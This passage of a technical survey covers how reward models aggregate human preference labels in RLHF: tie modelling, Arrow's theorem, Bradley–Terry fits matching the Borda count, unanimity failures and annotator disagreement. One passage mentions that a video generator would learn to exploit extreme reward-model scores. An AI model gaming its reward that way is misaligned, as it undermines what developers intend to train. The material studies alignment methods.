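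Developers who require annotators to pick a winner may be counting ties as half-wins without knowing it. Liu, Ge and Zhu assume that annotators who would have declared a tie pick at random when they have to choose, so each tie adds half a win to each response on average. They prove that if the Rao–Kupper model holds, a Bradley–Terry fit to such labels understates every non-zero reward gap by up to ln((1 + ν²)/2ν), which is 0.96 for ν = 5.

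The result depends on annotators choosing at random when forced to break a tie. In Rao and Kupper's account, annotators who declare a tie still perceive a small difference. If they act on it when forced to choose, their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the fit doesn't understate anything. Liu, Liu and colleagues report that their annotators could still see subtle differences between videos they had scored equally, which suggests that forced choices are not purely random.

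### Experiments on training with ties

Chen and colleagues tested both models in direct preference optimization (DPO). They identified ties from computed scores, not human labels. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality. They used the best and worst as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summarization, they treated the pair with the smallest reward gap for each prompt as tied.

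Adding these ties to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, made the models worse. Models trained on the ties with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson formula performed about as well as models trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and they moved less far from their starting point. They also gave more sensible scores to new tied pairs. A model trained only on clear preferences tends to be very confident that one response in a tied pair is better. With β at 0.1, the reward gap on new tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 after DPO on clear pairs and 1.3 after Rao–Kupper training.

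Liu, Ge and Zhu experimented with the ties that Llama 3 and Qwen2 had identified in HH-RLHF. Because there were so few, they varied the proportion of ties by sampling from the other pairs. A chatbot trained with the Rao–Kupper loss did better against one trained with ordinary DPO as that proportion rose, and won clearly when all the training pairs were ties. Language models also judged these comparisons. The researchers name the lack of human tie labels as their main limitation.

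Guo and colleagues used ties that people had labeled in Arena data, and also counted equal GPT-4 scores in UltraFeedback as ties. Their method, called TODO, puts the Rao–Kupper formula into DPO. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model picked the preferred response in test pairs without ties.

| Training data | DPO | TODO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, no ties | 76.40% | 77.20% |
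| UltraFeedback, 20% ties | 75.00% | 76.40% |
| Arena, no ties | 77.47% | 76.80% |
| Arena, 17% ties | 76.33% | 78.47% |

Ties hurt DPO on both data sets. They helped TODO on the human labels but not on the GPT-4 scores. The differences are small relative to the standard error, which is about one percentage point for each figure because the UltraFeedback test set has 1,500 pairs. The best result came from a threshold of 0.1, at which even identical responses would tie only 5 per cent of the time. At a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 77.87 per cent. Under the Rao–Kupper model, a tie can be the most probable outcome only if ν exceeds 2, a threshold of about 0.69, so TODO never predicts a tie at these settings.

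Later work has mostly concerned video. Liu, Liu and colleagues used their dataset of 182,000 human-labelled comparisons to train two reward models under identical settings, one with the Bradley–Terry loss and one with the Rao–Kupper loss and ν = 5. The Bradley–Terry model often gave tied videos very different scores. The Rao–Kupper model gave most tied videos nearly equal scores and still separated clear winners from losers. On a new benchmark, their final model was 73.6 per cent accurate with ties excluded and 61.3 per cent with ties included, compared with 67.6 and 56.8 per cent for the best earlier model. But the earlier model was also trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of modelling ties. Their printed formula for the probability that A wins multiplies the wrong term by ν (θ in their notation), which would cap that probability at 20 per cent.

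Lian and colleagues count their pass–pass ties as half-wins. This raised the reward model's accuracy only slightly, from 77.63 to 78.27 per cent, but made a larger difference to the video generator they trained with it. A benchmark score for how realistic people look rose from 0.869 to 0.900, and a motion-quality score rose from 0.17 to 0.33. According to them, ties stop the reward model from giving a few passing videos extreme scores, which the generator would otherwise learn to exploit. The half-wins are meant to limit the score gaps between acceptable videos, whether or not the videos are equally good.

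*Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses the Rao–Kupper loss for a video reward model, but found that the loss kept widening the score gaps on easy pairs, such as a real video against a generated one. It therefore caps the gap on those pairs at a running average of the gap on harder ones. The printed training objective for this method has no separate term for ties, so the results provide little evidence about the value of tie labels.

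Ties also complicate tests of reward models, because a model may rate two videos as tied. *IsoVRBench* (2026) reports accuracy both excluding these pairs and counting them as wrong. VisionReward, which ties on 21 per cent of pairs, ranks second of nine models when ties are excluded and seventh when they are counted as wrong. LiFT ties on 61 per cent of pairs and gets 50.7 per cent of the rest right, about the same as guessing.

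## Which of Arrow's conditions a trained reward model breaks

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, argues that Arrow's theorem limits reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains chatbots with reward models. Mishra treats annotators as voters, concludes that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically, and suggests that developers publish the rule they use. Publishing the rule may be a good idea, but Arrow's theorem isn't about uniqueness and leaves open how many rules meet all but one of its conditions. Mishra also concludes that nobody can use RLHF to build a system aligned with everyone. This conclusion rests on a different theorem, by Amartya Sen, about letting people decide their own private matters.

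Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) write in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that avoiding dictators, oligarchies and vetoes requires weakening IIA, so that the group's ranking of two alternatives depends partly on other alternatives. Ordinary reward-model training already weakens IIA in this way.

### Why independence must fail

Suppose that every annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt without ties and labels every pair according to that ranking. Suppose also that training can set each response's score independently of the others. We can then treat Bradley–Terry training as an aggregation rule and check Arrow's conditions one at a time.

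The rule accepts any set of rankings. If everybody ranks A first, no finite score for A minimizes the loss, but a small penalty on large scores fixes this. The resulting ranking is transitive because it orders the options by numerical score. There is no dictator, because the loss adds up labels without regard to who gave them. If annotator 1 were a dictator, swapping the rankings of annotators 1 and 2 could reverse the result, but the swap leaves the pool of labels, and therefore the result, unchanged.

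Unanimity also holds. If everyone prefers A to B, then anyone who prefers B to some third response also prefers A to that response. A therefore wins at least as often as B against every other response, and it always beats B. The next few paragraphs show that more wins mean a higher score, so A scores higher than B.

IIA is the only condition left, so by Arrow's theorem the rule must violate it when there are three or more responses. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from training a reward model that violates IIA.

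### Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count

We can also see the violation directly. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count. The proof is short. At the lowest loss, a small change in any one score makes no difference, which requires that

sum of predicted shares for A = sum of pooled shares for A

where both sums run over A's comparisons with the other responses. The same holds for every response. If annotators label each pair equally often, the right-hand side is proportional to A's total wins.

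Now add one half to each side, as if A had also tied with itself. The left-hand side becomes f(r(A)), where

f(t) = sum over all responses Z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − r(Z))))

This function is the same for every response and rises with t, so a response with more wins must have a higher score, and responses with equal wins must have equal scores. A penalty on the squares of the scores adds another rising term and doesn't change the order.

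According to Halpern and colleagues, the balance between predicted and observed wins goes back to Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought it to RLHF in 2024. The ranking result doesn't require that assumption, so it also holds when annotators disagree in ways that no single score can represent.

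Borda favours responses that do fairly well against all the others. A response that most people find acceptable can outrank one that a majority prefers to it, which may be a sensible compromise. Halpern and colleagues also mention the classic complaint that the rule rewards blandness, because a distinctive response that some people love and others hate wins fewer comparisons.

### A change of mind about a third response

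Suppose five annotators compare three draft emails, R, G and B. R and G are nearly the same text, while B takes a different approach. Two annotators rank them R, G, B, and three rank them B, R, G. Those three annotators then decide that G is slightly better than R and switch to B, G, R. The table shows the wins and the fitted scores, with B's score set to zero.

| Response | Wins before | Score before | Wins after | Score after |
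|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 7 | 0.31 | 4 | −0.54 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| G | 2 | −1.24 | 5 | −0.27 |

R scores above B in the first set and below it in the second, although three of the five prefer B both times and nobody has changed their view of R against B. If R and B start out equally likely and β is 0.1, reinforcement learning on the first set of scores makes R about 21 times as likely as B, while the second set makes B about 230 times as likely as R.

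The first fit also goes against the majority. A majority of annotators, 3 to 2, prefers B to each of the other two responses, which makes B the Condorcet winner. The fit still ranks R first, because all five annotators prefer R to G and each of those labels counts as a win for R.

If the developer had never collected G, B would have beaten R by 3 to 2 and received the higher score. Whether R scores above B therefore depends on which other responses are in the data. This is the more practical version of the problem, because a developer usually sees only one set of rankings.

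Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, as Halpern and colleagues note. The fit then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. In the email example this puts B first both times. But the Copeland rule also violates IIA, as the two profiles used earlier to explain IIA show. In Condorcet's profile each response wins one contest, so A and C tie. Moving only B changes the rankings to B, A, C; C, A, B; and B, C, A. Then C wins one contest and A wins none, so C ranks above A.

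### Sampling can decide a cycle

When Condorcet's three voters label every pair equally often, all three responses have the same number of wins and get the same fitted score. Unequal sampling breaks this tie. Suppose the developer collects 30 labels on A against B, 30 on B against C and only 3 on C against A, and the first response in each pair wins two thirds of the labels. The fitted scores are then about 0.52 for A, 0 for B and −0.52 for C.

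The annotators' preferences favour none of the three responses, so the ranking comes only from how the pairs were sampled. The fitted model contradicts the majority on the pair with the fewest labels, because an error there adds least to the loss. If that pair were A against B, the order would be B, C, A. A developer can therefore make any of the three the winner by choosing which pair gets the fewest labels, much as the person who sets the order of votes can in a Condorcet cycle. With β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the reward gap between A and C would make A about 30,000 times as likely as C.

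Pairs of different responses will occur in these proportions, without anyone intending it, if the chatbot writes B ten times as often as A or C and the developer draws both responses in each pair at random. Halpern and colleagues' theorem covers this case, with each win weighted by how common the opponent is. A comes first because it mostly faces B, which it tends to beat.

Adding a near-duplicate has a similar effect. In the balanced cycle with equal numbers of labels for each pair, we can add a paraphrase of C that annotators judge exactly as they judge C. Annotators split evenly between the two versions. The paraphrase gives B a second opponent it usually beats and A a second opponent it usually loses to, so the scores become 0.17 for B, 0 for both versions of C and −0.17 for A.

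Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who give less weight to responses in crowded regions of an embedding space. If the two versions of C share the weight of one response, the scores in this example are equal again. The result now depends on the chosen measure of similarity between responses instead of the number of paraphrases.

Sampling can even break unanimity. Suppose 50 annotators rank four responses A, B, D, C, and another 50 rank them D, C, A, B. All 100 prefer A to B. The developer collects labels on four of the six pairs:

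| Pair | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A against C | 100 | 50 each |
| B against D | 100 | 50 each |
| D against C | 100 | all for D |
| A against B | 10 | all for A |

The fit gives B a score about 1.7 higher than A's. The first two pairs tie A's score to C's and B's to D's, the third puts D far above C, and ten labels are too few to raise A back above B. This result requires a scheme that selects particular pairs, such as one that avoids comparisons whose result seems obvious. It can't happen when the developer draws both responses independently from the same pool, however common each response is.

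### Arrow's independence and Luce's

Textbooks on choice models often say that the Bradley–Terry model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The term there refers to Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, which differs from Arrow's condition of the same name. Luce's axiom requires that when a person picks one option from a menu, the odds of picking A rather than B are the same whatever else is on the menu.

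A model with fixed scores meets Luce's condition. In the first email example, R scores 0.31 and B scores 0, so the odds of picking R rather than B are e^0.31, or about 1.36 to 1. If the person can also pick G, R and B are each picked less often, but the odds between them remain about 1.36 to 1.

Arrow's condition concerns how the model gets its scores. If we take G off the menu once the scores are fitted, the odds stay the same, as Luce's independence requires. If we instead remove G from the training data and refit the model, the odds become 2 to 3, or 0.67 to 1, which violates Arrow's condition.

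The reinforcement-learning step also has Luce's property. In its ideal solution, the ratio between the new probabilities of two responses depends only on the ratio between their old probabilities and the difference between their scores. Any dependence on a third response must therefore come from the reward model.

### Is it a fault to break Arrow's condition?

Giving up IIA leaves a wide choice of rules. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters and three alternatives. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The majorities form a cycle, and three well-known rules each pick a different winner:

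| Rule | How it works | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | adds up pairwise wins | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | drops the narrowest majority in the cycle | B, C, A |

With equal numbers of labels, a Bradley–Terry reward model would rank C first, as Borda does. Conitzer and colleagues object that RLHF aggregates preferences in a way that is opaque or flawed. The aggregation is opaque here because a developer who chooses the standard loss may not realise that this choice also determines which of these three winners the model ranks first.

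One defence of Borda is that the other responses carry information about how strong a preference is. The economist Eric Maskin proposed a weaker version of IIA in 2025. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) explains that this version lets the group's ranking of two alternatives also depend on how many others each voter places between them. Maskin uses this condition to single out the Borda count.

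The email example satisfies Maskin's weaker condition. At first, the two annotators who prefer R to B place G between R and B, and the three who prefer B to R place nothing between them. Each step in a ranking is worth one Borda point, so R gains a 2-point advantage from each of the two annotators, B gains a 1-point advantage from each of the three, and R leads 4 to 3. After the switch, the three also place G between B and R, and B leads 6 to 4. Maskin's condition allows this change because the three now seem to prefer B to R more strongly.

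The example also shows the weakness of this defence. G is almost a copy of R, so it is little evidence of how much anyone prefers R to B. A response ranked between two others shows how strongly someone prefers one to the other only if the responses are spread fairly evenly over the range of quality. A language model can upset that spread by producing any number of paraphrases, whereas candidates in an election run for their own reasons.

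Another approach is to measure how badly a rule violates a condition, not just whether it does. Sana and colleagues remove each alternative in turn, run the rule again, and count how many of the remaining pairs change order. Their IIA score is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if each removal completely reverses the rest. They also score unanimity, using the pair for which the final ranking has the least support. This score is 0 if the rule reverses a unanimous preference and 1 if it agrees with every majority, so it also measures how well the rule follows majorities.

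For the first email profile, both scores are 0.67. Removing G reverses the order of R and B, which is one of three possible changes. Only 40 per cent of annotators support putting R above B. For the second profile, both scores are 1, so a rule that violates IIA in general may still score perfectly on a particular set of preferences.

Sana and colleagues computed the scores for 1,070 Scottish local elections under five rules, and Borda most often scored highest on both measures. In one Renfrewshire ward, it scored 0.93 for IIA and 1.00 for unanimity, compared with 0.80 and 0.44 for a count of first choices. The comparison left out rules based on pairwise majorities, such as Copeland and ranked pairs, which are the natural alternatives to Borda. Sana and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves the best possible unanimity score on any set of ballots, so Borda can't be the best rule on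 that measure. The results suggest that Borda's violations of IIA are often mild in real elections, but this may not carry over to chatbot responses, because a sample of them contains far more near-duplicates than a ballot does.

### How shared features can break unanimity

In a real reward model, changing one response's score also changes others. This dependence can break unanimity even if every pair of responses has the same number of labels.

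*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward. Each response has a fixed list of features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features, but with their own weights. Training fits one set of weights to everyone's labels.

This example uses the first three responses from their proof. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, measured relative to response C. Three of the five annotators value both equally, and the other two dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

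| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the three | Value to the two | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (not in the training data) | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −0.27 |

The three rank the first three responses A, B, C, and the two rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 3 to 2, so the best scores are evenly spaced, 0.27 apart. A and B differ only in detail, so detail must get a weight of 0.27. B has one more unit each of detail and warmth than C but also scores 0.27 higher, so warmth gets a weight of zero.

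A fourth response, D, is less detailed than C but much warmer. All five annotators prefer D to C, but the reward model gives D the lower score because its fitted weights reflect neither camp's preferences. The labels record only the order of the responses, so the fit doesn't take into account that the camp of three prefers B to C twice as strongly as A to B.

If annotators also labelled D against the other responses, the new fit would put D above C. Ge and colleagues prove the stronger result that unanimity can fail even for a pair in the training data. They add a near-copy of each response, and give the copy of C slightly less detail and slightly more warmth. Everyone prefers this copy to C, but the two have such similar features that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss. The other labels determine the weights, which put the copy below C.

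Ge and colleagues' theorem covers the Bradley–Terry loss and nearly every other convex loss a developer might use. It also shows that the fitted scores can contradict the majority order when a linear reward could have matched it. They prove that taking a majority vote on each pair first doesn't help, because any linear rule that uses only majorities must sometimes violate unanimity. Such a rule treats a 100 per cent preference like a 51 per cent one, so if the features make it impossible to satisfy every majority, the rule may violate a unanimous one.

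They propose a different rule, which fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the response with the most majority wins among those that some linear reward can place there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies unanimity and follows the majority order whenever a linear reward can represent it. It relies on each annotator's ranking being linear, which guarantees that some linear reward respects all the unanimous preferences.

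Ge and colleagues conclude that current RLHF practice is flawed by the standards of social choice theory. Their proof supports this for reward models with a linear layer on top of a fixed embedding. Developers often train the embedding as well. Halpern and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the Ge paper, describe the linear model as a convenient special case.

### Richer models and better data

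Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, ask whether a more flexible reward model would solve the problem. They first attribute the failure to a limit on the size of the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction increases the loss, so the disputed labels limit how large the weights can grow. Within that limit, training chooses the weights that reduce the loss most, which gives pairs that differ in a common direction, or by a large amount, more influence than a unanimous pair whose features barely differ.

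Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can also fail for more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on the parameters. In each construction, two camps disagree about every pair of responses except one, and the two responses in that pair are almost identical. Hollender and Kraiczy first choose the other responses so that the best fit slopes the wrong way at a particular point, and then place the unanimous pair there.

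Hollender and Kraiczy pick the responses after fixing the size of the model. Their construction for polynomials needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses for degree d, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. A model flexible enough to give every response its own score would satisfy unanimity on the same data, provided that every pair had equally many labels. The theorems therefore show that no fixed polynomial degree or network width guarantees unanimity on every data set, but they do not show that a large network will fail on a typical one. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that similar results hold for deeper networks and transformers. The reversed pair in these proofs has nearly equal scores, so the error can be very small. The example with D shows that errors can be larger when the response is new.

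The paper also finds that better data can help. Suppose the reward is linear, and the differences between the two responses' features all have the same length and point in every direction equally often. If at least two annotators have different weights, the fitted reward then satisfies unanimity, even for pairs that aren't in the data.

The proof treats weights as vectors. With data this symmetrical, the loss on one annotator's labels depends only on the length of the fitted vector and its angle to the annotator's own. Suppose the fitted vector ranks some unanimous pair the wrong way round. Turning it towards the difference that everyone prefers brings it closer to every annotator's vector and reduces the loss for all of them, so the original vector wasn't the best fit. In the example with D, the three training pairs all point in similar directions, towards more detail and equal or greater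 warmth, and none of them shows how annotators trade detail against warmth.

A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling the feature differences before computing the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons. Both conditions matter, since unanimity can fail if the directions are uniform but the lengths vary.

Even with this ideal data, the fitted reward can contradict a majority order that a linear reward could represent. Dong and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy enforce both unanimity and majority consistency by reweighting the loss, but Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem on majorities is a negative result. They also doubt that following the majority is always desirable. If two camps have different weights, a reward that follows the majority has to switch entirely from one camp's weights to the other's as the split passes 50 per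 cent, but a developer might prefer a compromise.

Unanimity arguably matters most when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, instead of many people. A large group of annotators will rarely all prefer the same response, but if a developer has only three principles, one response can easily be better than another by all of them. A reward model that gave the better response a lower score would be hard to defend.

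### Reversed preferences in real rankings

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) measure how much a linear reward must change to respect the unanimous and majority preferences in a given dataset. They add a separate correction to each response's score and search for the smallest total correction that ranks the preferred response higher in every pair with such a preference. If the majority preferences contain a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, but never drops a unanimous one. Unlike Ge and colleagues' rule, this works even if the annotators' rankings aren't linear.

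The obstacle depends on how many responses share the same weights. With d features, a linear reward can represent any ranking of up to d + 1 responses, unless their feature vectors happen to be affinely dependent. With the 768 features that Nasipuri and colleagues use, it can normally represent any ranking of a handful of responses to one prompt. Conflicts become likely when the same weights must score thousands of responses to different prompts.

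A correction attached to one response does not help score a new one, so a working reward model can use only the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second method that also penalises the linear part for each pair it orders wrongly. They tested both methods on data from the Habermas Machine, a system for group deliberation, in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each question. Each trial used 500 questions. The table shows the share of preferences that the linear part reversed when used without the corrections.

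| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest corrections | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Corrections plus a penalty for errors | 0.44% | 1.72% |

So unanimity also fails outside specially constructed examples, but in this data it fails for only about one unanimous pair in 45. The percentages cover the pairs used to fit the weights, and the new methods are designed specifically to reduce them, so the table doesn't show how well any of these rewards would rank new statements.

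The two kinds of reversal also have different causes. With equal numbers of labels, a Bradley–Terry fit that scored each statement separately would rank the statements by Borda count, so it would reverse no unanimous pair. The 2.24 per cent therefore comes from making all the statements share one set of weights. Some of the 22.71 per cent could remain even with separate scores, because the Borda count can override a majority, as it did when it put R above B.

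## How annotators' labels differ from ballots

Arrow's theorem applies most directly to a reward model when every annotator ranks every response to a prompt, but very little preference data is like that. An annotator usually sees a few responses to a few prompts, and often nobody else labels the same pair. The label may also reflect the developer's guidelines more than the annotator's own preferences.

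Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare the two settings:

| | Voting theory | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | a fixed, finite list | samples from an infinite set of prompts and responses |
| People | a fixed set of voters | annotators, who may not represent the wider population |
| What they supply | often a ranking of every alternative | comparisons of a few alternatives, with no guarantee of who labels what |
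| Result | one or more winners | a score for any alternative, including new ones |
| Test of success | axioms, or the utility lost by the outcome | performance across all possible prompts and responses |

The difference in the results row matters less than the others. That row describes elections better than it describes Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that rank all the alternatives, as a reward score does.

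### Rankings that nobody collects

An aggregation rule takes a profile as its input, whereas a developer has pooled shares at best. Arrow's theorem still applies with this more limited information. Suppose some rule turned every set of pooled shares into a weak order and satisfied unanimity and IIA. Computing the shares from any full profile and then applying this rule would be an aggregation rule in Arrow's sense. It couldn't have a dictator, because the shares don't show who holds which preference. By Arrow's theorem, no such rule exists for three or more responses.

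The missing profile limits which voting rules a developer can use. Suppose annotators split evenly on every pair among responses A, B and C. Half may rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, so nobody puts B first. Or half may rank them A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, so nobody puts C first. Both cases give the same pooled shares. The Borda count, the Copeland rule and ranked pairs need only those shares, but instant runoff depends on which response each annotator ranks first, so a developer can't run it on pooled labels.

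Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues note in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) that infinitely many mixes of annotators can produce the same pairwise preference shares, so no method can recover the real mix from those shares. They also prove that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find even one mix that fits. Their setting has a single prompt and exact shares for every pair.

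Knowing who gave each label would help, but some data sets omit this. According to *MixDPO* (2026), Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data came from about 115 annotators, and the published version doesn't link labels to annotators. Even when labels are linked to annotators, few people may have judged the same responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's Community Alignment data set has 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, but that only about 2,600 of its sets of responses were judged by ten or more annotators.

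In a separate survey for the same paper, 15,000 people each saw 20 prompts and picked their favourite of four responses. A favourite settles only three of the six pairs of responses. If a developer counts each pick as a win over the other responses on the list, the resulting data can't contain a cycle, whatever the annotators think. For example, the 23 voters for whom Borda, instant runoff and ranked pairs chose three different winners have a majority cycle in their full rankings, but 9 of them put B first, 8 put A first and 6 put C first. In the developer's data, B would beat A by 9 to 8, A would beat C by 8 to 6, and B would beat C by 9 to 6. The odds of B beating A multiplied by the odds of A beating C equal the odds of B beating C, so Bradley–Terry scores fit the data perfectly. The method avoids the cycle by violating IIA, since the count for A against B leaves out everyone who likes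 C best.

### Responses that nobody has seen

Dai and Fleisig treat each prompt and response pair as one alternative, because a reward model has to score all of them. They divide the task into two problems: how to combine the preferences of annotators who disagree, and how to extend the result to new text. Arrow's theorem applies only to the first problem. A reward model can still wrongly score a response that no annotator has ranked, even if all the annotators would have agreed about it.

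Dai and Fleisig restate some of the standard axioms so that they cover responses and annotators outside the training data. They assume that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. Their version of unanimity requires the model to score A above B by more than some margin ε whenever every annotator in the population would do so.

Their version of Condorcet consistency is the same, except that it uses the population's average reward gap. This average can conflict with the majority preference they intend it to capture. If three annotators value A 1 point more than B, and two value B 2 points more than A, the majority prefers A while the average favours B by 0.2. A model can always satisfy the averaged version by using the average of everyone's weights, which gives a single score and therefore no cycles. But averaging requires a common scale for different people's rewards,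 and labels that record only which response is better don't provide one. They don't restate IIA, the condition that ordinary reward-model training gives up.

Labels also differ from ballots in where the alternatives come from, since a language model usually writes the responses that annotators compare. Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested 21 models on everyday prompts and classified the answers on two scales from a worldwide survey of values: secular against traditional, and self-expression against survival (economic and physical security). The models' answers in English matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. On average, 15 per cent of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one, and 30 per cent included a survival-oriented one. When the researchers asked for four answers that represented diverse values, these figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent.

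A narrow set of responses can hide disagreement. If all four answers to a question about grief are secular, the labels can't show that some people would have preferred a religious one. Majority preferences among those four answers may form a consistent ranking even if adding a fifth would create a cycle.

### How much annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, measured how often annotators disagree in two data sets with several labels per pair. In MultiPref, four annotators judge each of 10,000 pairs, and in HelpSteer2, three to five annotators score both responses in each of 12,000 pairs. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless everyone had at most a slight preference.

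| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where each response had someone who significantly preferred it | 11% | 15% |
| Agreement beyond chance (weighted kappa; 1 is perfect) | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Diverging pairs affected by length | 38% | 44% |
| Diverging pairs affected by an ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Diverging pairs affected by errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

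The last three rows can overlap, since a pair may have several causes of disagreement. The public release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who used it would have seen less disagreement.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than error. But they identified the causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators, and their classifications agreed only moderately with one another. Even when people have good reason to disagree, each person might answer differently if asked again.

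Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In the PRISM data set, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases (20 per cent). One annotator rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, the paper's main figure is 36 per cent, but this includes pairs in which one prompt really is more harmful. When two prompts differed only in wording, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points.

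These are ratings, so a shift of 15 points wouldn't always reverse a comparison, but they still show that some labels measure very little. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts, because the consistent annotators gave higher ratings. The researchers interpret this as a bias towards leniency among inconsistent annotators. Part of it could be a ceiling effect, since somebody who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

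Some of the disagreement between annotators comes from the question they are asked. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) had three people judge whether each response was correct, and the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 61 to 75 per cent after the instructions were improved. Instructions can also be read in different ways that no consistency check will catch. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and that each may apply their own meaning reliably.

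Whether Arrow's theorem applies depends on the kind of disagreement. Annotators with different tastes or different readings of "helpful" can still each have a consistent ranking, and the theorem covers collections of such rankings. If they are answering different questions, though, a developer would do better to rewrite the instructions than to look for a fairer rule for combining the labels. Labels given at random don't come from any ranking, but they can also produce cycles.

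### Cycles that come from noise

Suppose all annotators agree that A is better than B and B is better than C. Each of the three pairs gets one label, which is wrong with probability q, independently of the others. The labels can form a cycle in two ways. Either only the label on A against C is wrong, which has probability q(1 − q)², or that label is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability q²(1 − q). Adding these gives

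P(cycle) = q(1 − q)

If a quarter of labels are wrong, about 19 per cent of triples look cyclic even when all annotators share the same ranking. Pure guessing gives 25 per cent. At any error rate, the share of cyclic triples is half the rate at which two annotators would contradict each other on the same pair. These results assume that every pair is equally hard to judge. Suppose instead that errors follow the Bradley–Terry model and a quarter of the labels are wrong on each of the two closer pairs. Then only a tenth are wrong on A against C, the pair furthest apart, and the cycle rate is 11 per cent.

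Collecting more labels per pair helps to distinguish these cycles from real ones. The next table compares the group with one shared order to a population that labels without error and is divided equally among Condorcet's three rankings. Each label comes from a different randomly chosen annotator, and the majority decides each pair.

| Labels per pair | One shared order, a quarter of labels wrong | Condorcet's three rankings, no errors |
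|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 33% |
| 3 | 13% | 42% |
| 11 | 3% | 68% |

With one label per pair, a cyclic triple is weak evidence of a cycle in the population. As each pair gets more labels, cycles due to noise disappear and real ones become easier to detect.

A developer can also distinguish cycles caused by disagreement from those caused by random error by having the same person label all three pairs. Each of Condorcet's voters is consistent, so no individual's labels would form a cycle, whereas random errors would produce one 19 per cent of the time. This evidence is lost if the developer pools the labels without recording who gave them.

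### Testing whether annotators have strict orders

Pooled shares can also reveal that annotators' labels don't come from consistent rankings. If every annotator has a strict order, the shares around a cycle of three add up to at most 2, as explained earlier. They also add up to at least 1, because the same limit applies to the reverse cycle. So if the same annotators label all three pairs, then

1 ≤ share(A over B) + share(B over C) + share(C over A) ≤ 2

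*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) gives an equivalent condition and uses it to test language models' choices between gambles. For up to five options, shares that meet this condition on every triple always fit some mix of strict orders. Larger sets need further conditions. The test also works for one person whose ranking changes over time. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applies it to people who had made each of ten choices 15 times.

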